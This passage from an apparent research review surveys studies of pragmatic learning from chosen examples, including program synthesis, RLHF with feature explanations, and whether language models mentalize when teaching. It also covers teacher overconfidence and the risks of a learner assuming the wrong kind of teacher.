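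Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online and analysed the messages of the 99 who passed their checks. Each person advised 28 tourists, who would visit zero, one or three further patches. People mostly gave instructions when there were no further patches and descriptions when there were, and 96 of the 99 used both. The researchers gave all 2,772 messages to several computer listeners. The table shows the average reward these listeners could expect in a new patch, where a perfect choice would earn 1.75 on average. It also shows the total reward they lost over 25 choices while learning from experience.

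| Listener | Average reward in a new patch | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Most of the benefit came from having a message at all. Pragmatic reasoning helped further, mainly with instructions, from which a literal listener learns nothing about other mushrooms. Listeners that assumed the same horizon for every speaker did worse, earning average rewards of 0.83 and 0.91.

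This is better evidence than a simulation with an artificial speaker, because real people wrote the messages. But the participants never saw what the tourists did, so the study doesn't show how people would teach a listener that responded to them. The researchers also chose the value of β that worked best for two of the pragmatic listeners on these same messages, which may slightly overstate their advantage. The model predicts that speakers will sometimes exaggerate a feature's value if this leads to better choices, but participants regularly preferred the true value.

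### Reading the layout of a room

People can also communicate by arranging objects. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), a designer places keys on trays in a small maze to help a user work out which door each key opens. The keys look identical, and only the designer knows which is which. Both know that the user wants to reach some fruit behind the doors, so the user has to infer how the maze works rather than what the designer wants.

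A literal designer puts each key where the user will walk least to collect it and reach the right door. A pragmatic designer also considers which door the user will associate with each tray. Suppose the middle tray is equally far from both doors, while the left tray is near door 1. A key on the middle tray could open either door, but a helpful designer would have put the key to door 1 on the left, so the user should favour door 2. For the key to door 1, the middle tray is like the red cup as an example of "red things", because it would work but a clearer option was available.

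Ying and colleagues asked 60 people to place the keys and another 50 to interpret the most common arrangements. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with the designers' choices at 0.95, compared with 0.32 for the literal model. For the users' answers, the correlations were 0.95 for the pragmatic model and 0.91 for the literal one. The evidence for pragmatic reasoning is much stronger for designers than for users, because distance alone predicted most of the users' answers. The researchers also told the users that another person had arranged the room to help them, which a visitor to an unfamiliar kitchen would have to guess.

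## How much do learning systems gain from assuming that examples were chosen for them?

A good teacher provides better examples, which can help any learner. A learner may also get more out of the same examples if it assumes that somebody chose them. The standard algorithm that Ho and colleagues tested learned more from people who were showing a task than from people who were only doing it. It assumed that both groups were only doing the task, so its whole gain came from better examples. To measure the gain from assuming that examples were chosen, researchers have to give identical examples to a learner that makes this assumption and a learner that doesn't.

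### Teaching a text pattern

In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) made this comparison using regular expressions, short formulas that describe patterns in text. One of their expressions matches strings of exactly five digits, so it accepts "12345" and rejects "1234A". The others match strings of at least three a's, strings that end in "s", and strings inside square brackets.

The researchers asked people online to teach each pattern to a friend by writing strings and labelling them as matching or not, and analysed the answers of 39 people. Most had no experience with regular expressions, so the researchers described the patterns in English. The teachers gave between 1 and 13 strings per pattern and mislabelled 6.6% of the strings.

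Many of the negative examples were near misses, which the teachers seemed to make by slightly editing a positive example. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings within two edits of each other, they found an average of 3.27 groups per set, compared with about five by chance. The groups usually began with a positive example (102, versus 28 that began with a negative one), and strings from the same group tended to come one after another. In the rectangle game, by contrast, teachers hadn't put their outside points close to their inside ones.

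Ouyang and Frank then built two learners. The literal learner gave more weight to short expressions and less to expressions that disagreed with the labels. The pedagogical learner also calculated how likely a teacher of each expression would be to write this set of strings instead of another. This required a list of other sets. Nobody can list every set a teacher might write, so they used the sets that people had written and collected more for the rival patterns. The groups of related strings affected the pedagogical learner only through this list, because nothing in the model describes near misses or their order.

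Each learner had to choose among three expressions, such as "five digits", "any five characters" and "any number of digits". In one of the most favourable cases, the pedagogical learner gave the right expression a probability of 0.8. The literal learner gave it 0.25, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it preferred short expressions and one of the wrong ones was shorter.

Both learners saw the same strings, so the difference came from how they interpreted them. But 0.8 is close to a best case. The advantage varied with the model's settings and disappeared when α was 1, though Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may favour better examples more strongly than this setting implies. The pedagogical learner could also consult a collection of human lessons, which the literal learner lacked.

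### Programs from examples

Generating regular expressions is one case of program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to a user's specification. The FlashFill feature in Microsoft Excel does this from examples. If a user types "G" next to "Gordon Freeman", FlashFill infers that it should return the first letter of the first word, and fills in the rest of the column.

Many programs fit any short list of examples, so designers usually build in preferences for some programs over others. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that went wrong because it avoided programs that printed fixed text. After seeing "Richard Feynman" become "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and so turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

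Pu and colleagues used the rational speech act model instead, with programs as the meanings and examples as the utterances. In a small illustration, the user has in mind an unbroken stretch of filled squares in a row of four, and says that the second and third squares are filled. Four stretches fit, and a literal learner gives each a probability of 25%. The pragmatic learner gives 31% to the stretch with only those two squares and between 19% and 28% to each of the others. The change is small, but a system that shows the user only its best guess will now always show the right one.

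The experiment used patterns of pigs, chickens and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Forty-eight people taught ten patterns to each of two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, by placing symbols one at a time, and the robot displayed its best guess after each one. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found it easier to work with. One participant wrote that the pragmatic robot could tell the size of a pattern from opposite corners, whereas the literal robot also needed pebbles around the outside.

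This result combines both kinds of gain, because people could see the guesses and adapt to each robot. Pu and colleagues also tried a simulated teacher that chose symbols according to their model. With this teacher, the two robots did not differ significantly in how many symbols they needed (p = 0.6), although the comparison covered only ten patterns. If the teacher's symbols fit only one pattern, the learner has nothing more to infer from how they were chosen.

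A learner with a simple built-in preference for patterns with fewer animals also did nearly as well as the pragmatic learner. With the simulated teacher, it needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic learner. This comparison favoured the pragmatic learner, because the simulated teacher's behaviour exactly matched that learner's assumptions.

### Why the exact calculation is slow

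To interpret one symbol, the pragmatic robot has to work out, for every program the user might want, how likely the user was to place this symbol instead of any other. That depends on how informative each of the other symbols would have been, so the robot also has to count the programs that fit each one. The number of checks is therefore roughly the number of possible examples times the square of the number of programs. The grid game has 17,976 programs and 343 possible examples, so a single symbol would take about 111 billion checks.

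Pu and colleagues reduced this computation by storing in advance which programs fit each example and which examples fit each program. Each program fits only 49 of the 343 possible examples, one for each square of the grid, so the robot could skip the rest. This was fast enough for the game, but it still requires a complete list of programs, and realistic programming languages have far too many to list.

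Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, had to keep their task small for this reason, so they allowed only strings of zeros and ones and considered 350 expressions. The 30 people in their study found it hard to think of negative examples, but needed them only with the literal system. With positive examples alone, they conveyed 95% of the expressions to the pragmatic system and 51% to the literal one. They also needed fewer examples with the pragmatic system, although the paper reports the reduction as 57% in one place and 44% in another.

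### Doing the reasoning in advance

One shortcut is to run the slow model beforehand and keep a summary of its answers. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, had a simulated teacher give examples of each program and recorded how the exact pragmatic learner ranked the programs that fitted. They then looked for a single ranking of all the programs that matched these rankings as closely as possible. One method started from a random list and swapped pairs of programs that were in the wrong order. Another trained a small neural network to give each program a score. When a real user gives examples, the system finds programs that fit them and returns the highest-ranked one, without modelling how the user chose the examples.

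The researchers proved that one fixed ranking can always reproduce the exact learner's order when the user gives a single example. In the red cup example, a robot that starts from weak sampling and reasons for one round gives "red cups" a probability of 2/3 and the other two concepts 1/6 each. Another robot could start with those probabilities as its prior and rule out any concept the example contradicts. It would reach the same conclusion as the first robot from the red cup, the red plate or the blue cup. With several examples, the order of two programs can depend on which examples the user gave, so a fixed ranking is only an approximation.

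Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, used the reasoning to create training data instead. They trained one neural network to generate examples of an expression and another to guess the expression from examples. For each practice expression, the first network generated candidate examples and the second generated alternative expressions. They ran the rational speech act calculation on this small sample, kept the most informative example, and repeated the process to build a lesson. They then trained both networks on the lessons and began another round. The finished system only needs to run the second network, which has learned what well-chosen examples look like.

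In one case, the user wanted a 4 followed by at least two A's. A network trained on random examples produced "a 4 followed by at least one A", which also fit the user's examples. The network trained on informative examples produced the correct rule, which is the right inference if a user who wanted to allow "4A" would have included it as an example.

The table shows how often people successfully conveyed a regular expression in the three live studies. The tasks differed, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

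| Study | Expressions considered | People | Literal system | Pragmatic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues, positive examples only | 350 | 30 | 51% | 95% |
| Pu and colleagues (2024), ranked list | 3,500 | 8 | 66% | 94% |
| Vaduguru and colleagues, up to ten examples | Too many to list | 11 | 43% | 66% |

Vaduguru and colleagues also trained a network on 400 human-written lessons. Users conveyed 59% of expressions to it, compared with 66% for the network trained on generated lessons. This difference is too small to show that the generated lessons were better. They seem to be at least a reasonable substitute, although the researchers still used 40 human-written lessons to decide which version of their network to keep.

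### The same examples for both learners

In their 2024 paper, Pu and colleagues also replayed the examples that people had given in the grid study and in the study with 350 expressions. Each learner received the same examples in the same order, and succeeded if it guessed the right program before the examples ran out.

| Task, and the robot people were teaching | Literal learner | Exact pragmatic learner | Ranked list | Neural network score |
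|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, literal robot | 64% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic robot | 15% | 92% | 50% | 87% |
| Regular expressions, literal robot | 28% | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| Regular expressions, pragmatic robot | 13% | 82% | 68% | 28% |

The rows with a pragmatic robot exaggerate its advantage. People stopped giving examples once the robot had guessed correctly, so these lessons are often only as long as a pragmatic learner needs. The lessons for the literal robot are a fairer test, since people chose each next example in response to that robot's guesses. The exact pragmatic learner still did better than the literal learner on these lessons, by 11 percentage points for the grid patterns and 60 for the regular expressions.

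This is the best evidence here that the learner's assumption itself helps, though how much it helps depends on the task. The two shortcuts were more than 100 times faster than the exact learner, but neither was reliable on both tasks. The neural network score did hardly better than the literal learner on regular expressions, and the ranked list lost much of the advantage on one set of grid patterns.

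### Two simulated robots

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested every combination of two kinds of teacher and two kinds of learner. Their simulated robots moved three coloured blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the teacher wants the blue block next to the green one. If the teacher moves the blue block to the other two, the goal could equally be to put blue next to red. A pedagogical teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one.

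The researchers trained both teachers by reinforcement learning. The pedagogical teacher also received a reward whenever it could work out its goal from its own movements. When one demonstration could serve two goals, the pedagogical teacher gave an ambiguous demonstration 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary teacher. The "pragmatic" learner received the same kind of extra reward for recognising its own goals.

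| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations | Combined score, 100 | Combined score, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | "Pragmatic" | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | "Pragmatic" | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of goals the learner inferred by the share it could reach. With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner affected this score more than changing the teacher did, but with 1,000, all the differences were small. Even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations across the 35 goals, and no combination of teacher and learner mastered every goal with fewer.

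The learner's gain doesn't show that assuming a teacher is pedagogical helps, because this learner had no model of the teacher. It interpreted each demonstration by inferring which goal would have led it to act that way itself. The extra training probably just made it better at telling goals apart, since it helped slightly more with the ordinary teacher, who wasn't trying to inform anyone, than with the pedagogical one.

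### What people don't mention

A learner can also draw conclusions from what people leave out when they explain a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a reward function to the choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also asked people which features mattered to their choice, and treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant.

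Somebody who tells a robot that they prefer a red cup to a blue plate may just like cups. If they add that they chose by colour, the robot can conclude that they like red and would also prefer a red plate to a blue cup. Peng and colleagues add such imaginary comparisons to the training data by swapping the features that the person didn't mention. If two objects differ in six features and the person mentions one, a single answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

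They tested this with a mushroom-picking task in which one, three or all six features affected the reward. In simulations and with answers from 36 people, the researchers needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward function when they combined this method with questions about individual features. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered. It also held in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the features mentioned in descriptions that people had written for an earlier study.

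The 12 people who gave explanations did not report more frustration or take significantly longer than the 12 who only made choices, but a modest increase in either could go undetected in groups this small. The participants also followed reward functions that the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features mattered.

These results also combine two benefits, because someone who says "colour" gives the robot new information even if it infers nothing from their silence about other features. Separating the two would have required a learner that received the same explanations but drew no conclusions about unmentioned features. Silence can also mislead the robot, because a person who cares whether a cup is dishwasher-safe has no reason to mention it when both cups are. Peng and colleagues partly allow for this by swapping only the values that appeared in the comparison, instead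 of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

### Language models

People often teach a language model by putting a few examples in its prompt. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models follow the size principle when they generalise from such examples. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers told each model that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether the program would also produce another. They did the same with cities.

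After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favoured numbers that end in 3 over odd numbers in general. GPT-4o did not when simply asked the question, and the researchers found no strong evidence of the size principle in any of the five models. The models came closer to it when the prompt first listed properties of each number, such as being odd or ending in 3, and GPT-4o's answers about numbers then closely matched people's. This doesn't show that the models took into account how the program picked its numbers, because a model that always preferred the most specific shared property would give similar answers.

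Those models are now old, but newer ones can still generalise differently from people. *CogGym* (2026) describes a case in which the program produced 15, 39 and 35. Only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because 41 is also odd. People seem to have considered ranges of numbers as well as rules, and the Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) includes both. The size principle gives people's answer some support. There are 25 numbers from 15 to 39 and 50 odd numbers up to 100, so three random draws are eight times as likely to give these numbers if the concept is the range than if it is odd numbers. But *CogGym* selected this case because the models disagreed with people, so it can't show how often they disagree.

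A computer program that produces numbers isn't a teacher, and Ho and colleagues give an example where the difference would matter. If numbers can repeat, random draws from the even numbers are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. A teacher would choose the second set because the first suggests that only 2 belongs.

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that gave a language or vision-language model the same examples with different accounts of their source. Such a test would be easy to run. The experimenter could describe the four objects and the three concepts, say that the red cup belongs on the shelf, and change only the account of how that example was chosen.

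| What the model hears about the red cup | Probability that the blue cup belongs |
|---|---|
| The person pointed with their eyes closed, then said whether the object belonged | 1/3 |
| The person drew it at random from the objects that belong | 1/4 |
| The person chose it, from everything that belongs, to show what they want | 1/7 |
| The person wanted to show what they want, but could reach only the red cup | 1/3 |

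The last story is a check on the third, because a model that became more cautious whenever it read about a teacher would wrongly give the same answer to both. For a vision-language model, the experimenter could use the photograph of the shelf and vary whether the person was able to turn off the lamp.

To find out whether the models also learn better, the experimenter would need some examples that people had chosen and others drawn at random, and would then describe each kind to the models both as chosen and as random, as Shafto and colleagues did with their lines. If the models score higher on the chosen examples whichever description they are given, they are benefiting from better examples. If they score higher on those same examples when told that people chose them, they are also using that information.

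## How well do people and language models judge what a learner needs to see?

The teacher in the red cup calculations knew the robot's hypotheses and the probability it assigned to each. Real teachers have to work these out, often only from a learner's mistakes.

Psychologists call reasoning about what somebody else knows or wants "mentalizing". It takes effort, so Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, studied when teachers mentalize and when they instead use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores the learner.

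### One missing link

In one graph-teaching task, a student moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each one it visits. The student knows what every circle is worth but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and the path the student took, then reveals one link to help the student do better next time. The teacher knows that the student always takes the best path it can find, but not that the student is a computer program.

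For example, suppose a start circle worth 0 points leads to a left circle and a right circle, each worth 1. The left circle leads to a circle worth 1 and another worth 3, and the right circle leads to one worth 6. The student goes left and then to the 1, for a total of 2 points.

A teacher can infer from this that the student doesn't know the link from the left circle to the 3, because a student who knew it would have taken it. The student also can't know both links on the right, because together they lead to seven points. If every combination of known links was equally likely beforehand, the student knows only the upper link on the right, only the lower one, or neither, with a probability of 1/3 each.

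Working backwards from a path to what the person must have known is called inverse planning. The ideal teacher in this task uses it to calculate the expected benefit of revealing each link *x*:

U(*x*) = Σ P(*K* | path) [V(*K* + *x*) − V(*K*)]

Here *K* is a set of links that the student might know, and V(*K*) is the most points a student with that knowledge could collect. The sum is over every possible *K*. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assume that teachers choose each link with a probability proportional to exp(β U(*x*)). In the small network, the ideal teacher reveals the link to the 3 about 37% of the time when β is 1 and 93% when β is 10.

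The main competing heuristic adds up the points at the two ends of a link and favours the link with the highest total:

score(*x*) = R(upper circle) + R(lower circle)

| Link to reveal | Expected gain, using inverse planning | Expected gain, ignoring why the student took that path | Reward heuristic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left circle to the 3 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Start to right circle | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
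| Right circle to the 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 7 |

The heuristic picks the link to the 6, which is useless to a student who doesn't know how to reach the right circle. The middle column describes a teacher who notices which links the student used but infers nothing from those the student didn't use. This teacher would choose one of the links on the right. A teacher would find reason to choose the link to the 3 only by considering why the student settled for two points.

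Even so, the heuristic does fairly well. The researchers score a choice by dividing its expected gain by the best link's, and the link to the 6 scores 0.83. In many networks the heuristic picks the best link, so a teacher can often do well without thinking about the student.

### Two kinds of teacher

In the first experiment, some people's choices fitted the ideal teacher and others' fitted a heuristic. Their average scores formed two clusters, according to the summary of the human results in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* An earlier conference abstract, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), describes teachers as blending both strategies, with the most effective ones including inference about the learner.

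Two further preregistered experiments showed that teachers can change strategy. Some practised on networks where the heuristic and the ideal teacher agreed, and others on networks where the heuristic led to much worse advice. Everyone then faced test networks of the second kind. Those who had practised where the heuristic worked relied on it more and taught worse in the test. They had received no feedback on their advice, so they must have responded to the networks themselves. Perhaps they noticed that the heuristic kept giving the same answer as more careful reasoning, and stopped reasoning carefully.

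The researchers also asked some teachers, before each practice choice, to mark three links that the student probably didn't know. These teachers taught better than those without this prompt, both during practice and in the test, when the prompt was gone. Asking teachers to mark the three links with the most valuable circles pushed them towards the heuristic and could make their test results worse. With either prompt, it no longer mattered which networks people had practised on.

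The lasting benefit suggests that many of the heuristic teachers could infer what a student knew but hadn't been doing so. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since accepted the paper, according to *July 2026* (2026), a news post from Princeton's Niv Lab.

### The same task for language models

In April 2026, much the same team gave the task to language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from several companies, all dating from 2025 or earlier. The researchers described the networks in text as lists of links and points. They ran each model about 30 to 40 times and treated each run as a separate teacher. Each run covered 20 networks and their mirror images, with no feedback.

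Most language models scored close to the ideal teacher, and their scores overlapped with those of the better group of people. The ideal teacher also best described most language models' choices, in a comparison that penalized descriptions with more adjustable parameters. Results for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more mixed, as they are for people.

The researchers also compared which networks were difficult for the models and for people. For seven models, average scores on the 20 networks correlated with people's at about 0.76 to 0.89. Two more had correlations of about 0.46 to 0.56, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant relationship. Two teachers with quite different methods could still have highly correlated scores, because some networks are easier to score well on. Where several links are nearly as good as the best one, even a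 teacher who picks at random will score well.

The prompts that had changed people's teaching worked differently on the models. When asked to mark three links the student probably didn't know, the models generally chose sensible ones. But marking them didn't reliably improve the advice that followed, and several models taught worse after a prompt, especially the one about valuable circles. In some cases the teaching got worse during practice, immediately after the model marked the links.

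A model that already teaches almost perfectly has little room to improve, which could explain the lack of benefit but not the harm. The researchers suggest that the models treated the marking as just another instruction and didn't use the result. A developer who adds a step such as "first list what the student may not know" to a tutoring program should therefore check whether the teaching improves, because a sensible list doesn't guarantee better advice.

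They also suggest that people use heuristics to save effort, and that a language model may not have the same need to save it. If so, limiting how much text a model can produce before it answers should push it towards simpler rules. This explanation is still open to doubt, because o3-mini was one of the more mixed models even though the team ran it with its reasoning effort set to high.

### What a good fit shows

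When the ideal-teacher formula fits a language model's choices best, that shows only that it fits better than the other formulas tested. The model may not be calculating anything like P(*K* | path). *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* acknowledges that a model could have learned a complicated shortcut that maps paths and points to good advice without representing what the student knows.

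The repeated runs don't help settle this, because the researchers set most of the models to a temperature of zero, which leaves little to chance. Thirty runs of such a model are closer to one teacher seeing the networks in thirty different orders than to thirty people, so they show little about how strategies vary.

A better test would change only what the path means. In the small network, suppose the teacher hears that the experimenter led the student to the 1, and that the student will choose freely next time. The path no longer suggests that the student doesn't know the other links. The middle column of the table now applies, and the best advice is either link on the right instead of the link to the 3. A system that reasons about the student should change its advice too, but one that has learned to match paths with advice probably won't. The researchers propose similar tests, including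 some with students who don't plan in the usual way and some with networks designed so that shortcuts fail.

The same caution applies to people. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, argue that traditional explanations confuse the purpose of teaching, which is to help others learn, with how teachers achieve it. With people, however, researchers can look for evidence beyond their choices. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach others the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. Brain regions associated with mentalizing represented what the learners believed. This makes it more likely that at least some human teachers keep track of the learner, although the study used a different task.

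### Blocks B and E

In the graph task, teachers know what kind of thing the student might not know, since the only gaps are missing links. Outside the laboratory, a teacher also has to guess what sorts of ideas the learner might have. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) found that adults are much worse at this than they think.

Researchers told 20 people that a machine lights up whenever blocks B and E are both on top of it, whether or not blocks A, C and D are there too. Each person then made between three and 20 examples for somebody who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average. Their average confidence that the examples would work was 6.05 out of 7, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

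The researchers showed each teacher's examples to ten learners, then asked them which of the 31 combinations of blocks would light the machine. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The others got 70.6% right. Aboody and colleagues take this as a sign of partial learning because it is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a learner who always answered "off" would get 74% right, since only the eight combinations containing both B and E light the machine.

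Of the learners' 200 explanations, 104 described the rule correctly and 42 gave the wrong combination of blocks. Another 45 gave a different kind of rule, for instance that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell an English word.

Aboody and colleagues then gave the teachers' examples to a computer learner based on Shafto and colleagues' equations. It identified the rule from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers when the possible rules were single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or". It succeeded with only five teachers' examples when choosing from 120 rules that could combine "and" with "or", such as "B with either E or C". A learner that didn't assume the examples came from a teacher did slightly worse, succeeding with 13 in the first case and two in the second by the researchers' stricter standard.

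They conclude that the teachers chose informative examples but underestimated how many hypotheses learners would consider. A second experiment supports this. Another 200 people first learned how two similar machines worked, one needing a single block and the other needing three blocks, and then saw the same examples. This group did better than the original learners, presumably because knowing about the other machines stopped them from wondering about distances and spelling, though the extra practice may also have helped.

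However, the teachers could have chosen better examples. Three are enough for the longer list: B and E together, with no other blocks, light the machine; everything except B leaves it off; and everything except E leaves it off. Under every rule on the list, adding a block never turns the machine off, so these three examples determine the answer for all 31 combinations. Most teachers gave more than twice as many and still left other rules open. Having a short list in mind may have kept them from seeing the need for these examples, since people who know the answer find it hard to imagine not knowing it (the curse of knowledge).

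### Finding out from the learner

Teachers could not see whether their lesson had worked in either the graph task or the one with the machine. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues studied teachers who could. In two online experiments with 312 adults in total, they tested a model of a teacher who is unsure at first what the learner already knows and updates that estimate during the lesson. In the first experiment, teachers chose examples to suit the learner's background knowledge and changed them in response to feedback.

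The red cup example shows why feedback is useful. Suppose the person wants "red things" on the shelf and shows the robot the red plate, which fits no other rule on the robot's original list. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is also considering "plates". If so, the robot now finds "red things" and "plates" equally likely. The robot then puts one more object on the shelf, choosing between the rules according to its beliefs.

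If the robot picks the blue plate, the person knows at once that it was considering the rule "plates", and can correct this by showing that the red cup belongs. If it picks the red cup, that single correct answer doesn't rule out the misunderstanding. The chance that the robot was considering "plates" falls only from 20% to 11%, because a robot considering both rules would pick the red cup half the time.

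This may partly explain why teachers stay overconfident even when they can ask questions. Aboody and colleagues describe earlier research by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored 13- and 14-year-olds about blood circulation for up to two hours. The tutors could question their students freely, but they still overestimated how much the students knew and missed some of their misconceptions.

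Language models have also had difficulty adapting to students' misconceptions. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) compared them with a probabilistic method that infers a student's beliefs so far and picks examples to correct them. With simulated students of fractions, English word forms and mathematical functions, the probabilistic method did better than the language models. With human students, both did better than choosing examples at random. Those models are now more than two years old, but the difference between the tasks may matter as much as the models' age. In the graph task, the teacher is given every link the student could be missing, while a student who adds fractions wrongly may be following a rule the teacher has never thought of.

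### Which errors teachers share

Adults seem to share the tendency to overlook ideas a learner might have. All 20 people who taught the computer learner were confident, but 15 of them left it unsure once its list of rules grew. The evidence comes from one rule and a small group, but it agrees with the research on tutoring. Teachers vary much more in whether they try to infer the learner's knowledge at all. Some do this without prompting, others start when asked what the student might not know, and practice on easy cases can discourage it.

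Learners may put some pressure on teachers to work out what they need to see. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* cites *Teaching without thinking*, a 2024 paper by Bass and colleagues, as evidence that learners think less of teaching that doesn't seem tailored to them. A student who asks for help and is told about a link they can't reach has clear reason to complain. But a student who believes that the blocks must spell a word may not realize that the teacher overlooked anything.

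A robot could account for differences between teachers by watching several lessons and estimating how much attention each teacher pays to what the robot knows. But comparing teachers wouldn't reveal a blind spot they all share. A pragmatic robot is especially vulnerable to shared blind spots because it assumes that a teacher who leaves something open does so on purpose.

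## What goes wrong when a learner assumes the wrong kind of teacher?

Suppose the person is only tidying up, and puts the red cup on the shelf because it was the nearest thing that belonged there. A pragmatic robot would still treat the fact that they didn't choose the red plate or the blue cup as evidence, and would become too confident in "red cups". A literal robot would make the opposite mistake with a person who was teaching, and learn too little from their choice. Both are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the teacher and the actual teacher.

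Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the two mistakes in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* and proved that a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher.

### A proof in three lines

The proof applies to any task where the teacher and the learner share a payoff, such as the reward they earn or the accuracy of the learner's conclusion. Write U(H, R) for the payoff when a human H teaches a robot R. H₀ is the literal teacher, and R₀ is the robot that does best with H₀. H₁ is the pedagogical teacher, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which does best with H₁. Then:

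U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no robot does better with H₁ than R₁

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ teaches R₀ at least as well as H₀ does

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no robot does better with H₀ than R₀

The result follows from the last two lines. It holds however irrational the pedagogical teacher is, provided that their attempts to teach don't leave the literal robot worse off. The condition on the robot is stricter, because each version must respond perfectly to the teacher it expects.

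The red cup example shows how large the differences can be. The table gives each pair's expected log loss in nats. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the right rule, averaged over the three rules and the objects the teacher might show. A robot that was always certain and right would score 0, and one that always gave each rule a probability of 1/3 would score 1.10. We calculated these figures, and the others in this section that use the red cup, ourselves.

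| | Pedagogical teacher | Literal teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 0.372 | 0.761 |
| Literal learner | 0.416 | 0.693 |

In this example, the literal teacher picks at random from the objects that fit the rule, and the pedagogical teacher reasons for one round with α = 1. The worst figure, 0.761, comes mostly from literal teachers of "red things" and "cups". They show the red cup half the time, and when they do, the pragmatic robot gives the right rule a probability of only 1/7.

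The two mismatched pairs have losses of 0.416 and 0.761, in the order that the theorem requires, but they differ in both teacher and learner. Changing only the teacher, and keeping the robot literal, raises the loss from 0.416 to 0.693, which is 80% of the gap. So most of the better pair's advantage comes from having a person who teaches well.

A designer can choose the robot but usually not the person. Making the robot pragmatic lowers its expected loss by 0.044 nats when the person is teaching and raises it by 0.068 when they aren't, so it helps on average only if more than about 60% of people are teaching. The theorem doesn't fix this threshold, which depends on the task and on how strongly the robot expects teachers to favour the best example. If α is 2 for both the teacher and the robot, the threshold rises to 71%. If the robot expects teachers always to choose the best example, it rules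 out "red things" completely on seeing the red cup, so even a few literal teachers make its expected loss infinite.

The harm also depends on how success is measured. If only the best guess counts, the two robots do equally well with any given teacher, because both guess "red cups" after seeing the red cup. Both are right 67% of the time with a literal teacher and 87% with a pedagogical one. Overconfidence does harm here only if the robot acts on it, for instance by throwing out the blue cup without checking.

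### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then used the paths from Ho and colleagues' tile game, where people crossed a grid either just to reach the goal or also to show an observer which colours were safe. They built both robots from Ho and colleagues' models, using the settings that had best matched people's behaviour. Each robot was given a path and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions.

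As expected, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach it. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, where the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage. It did have one when Milli and Dragan replaced these people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

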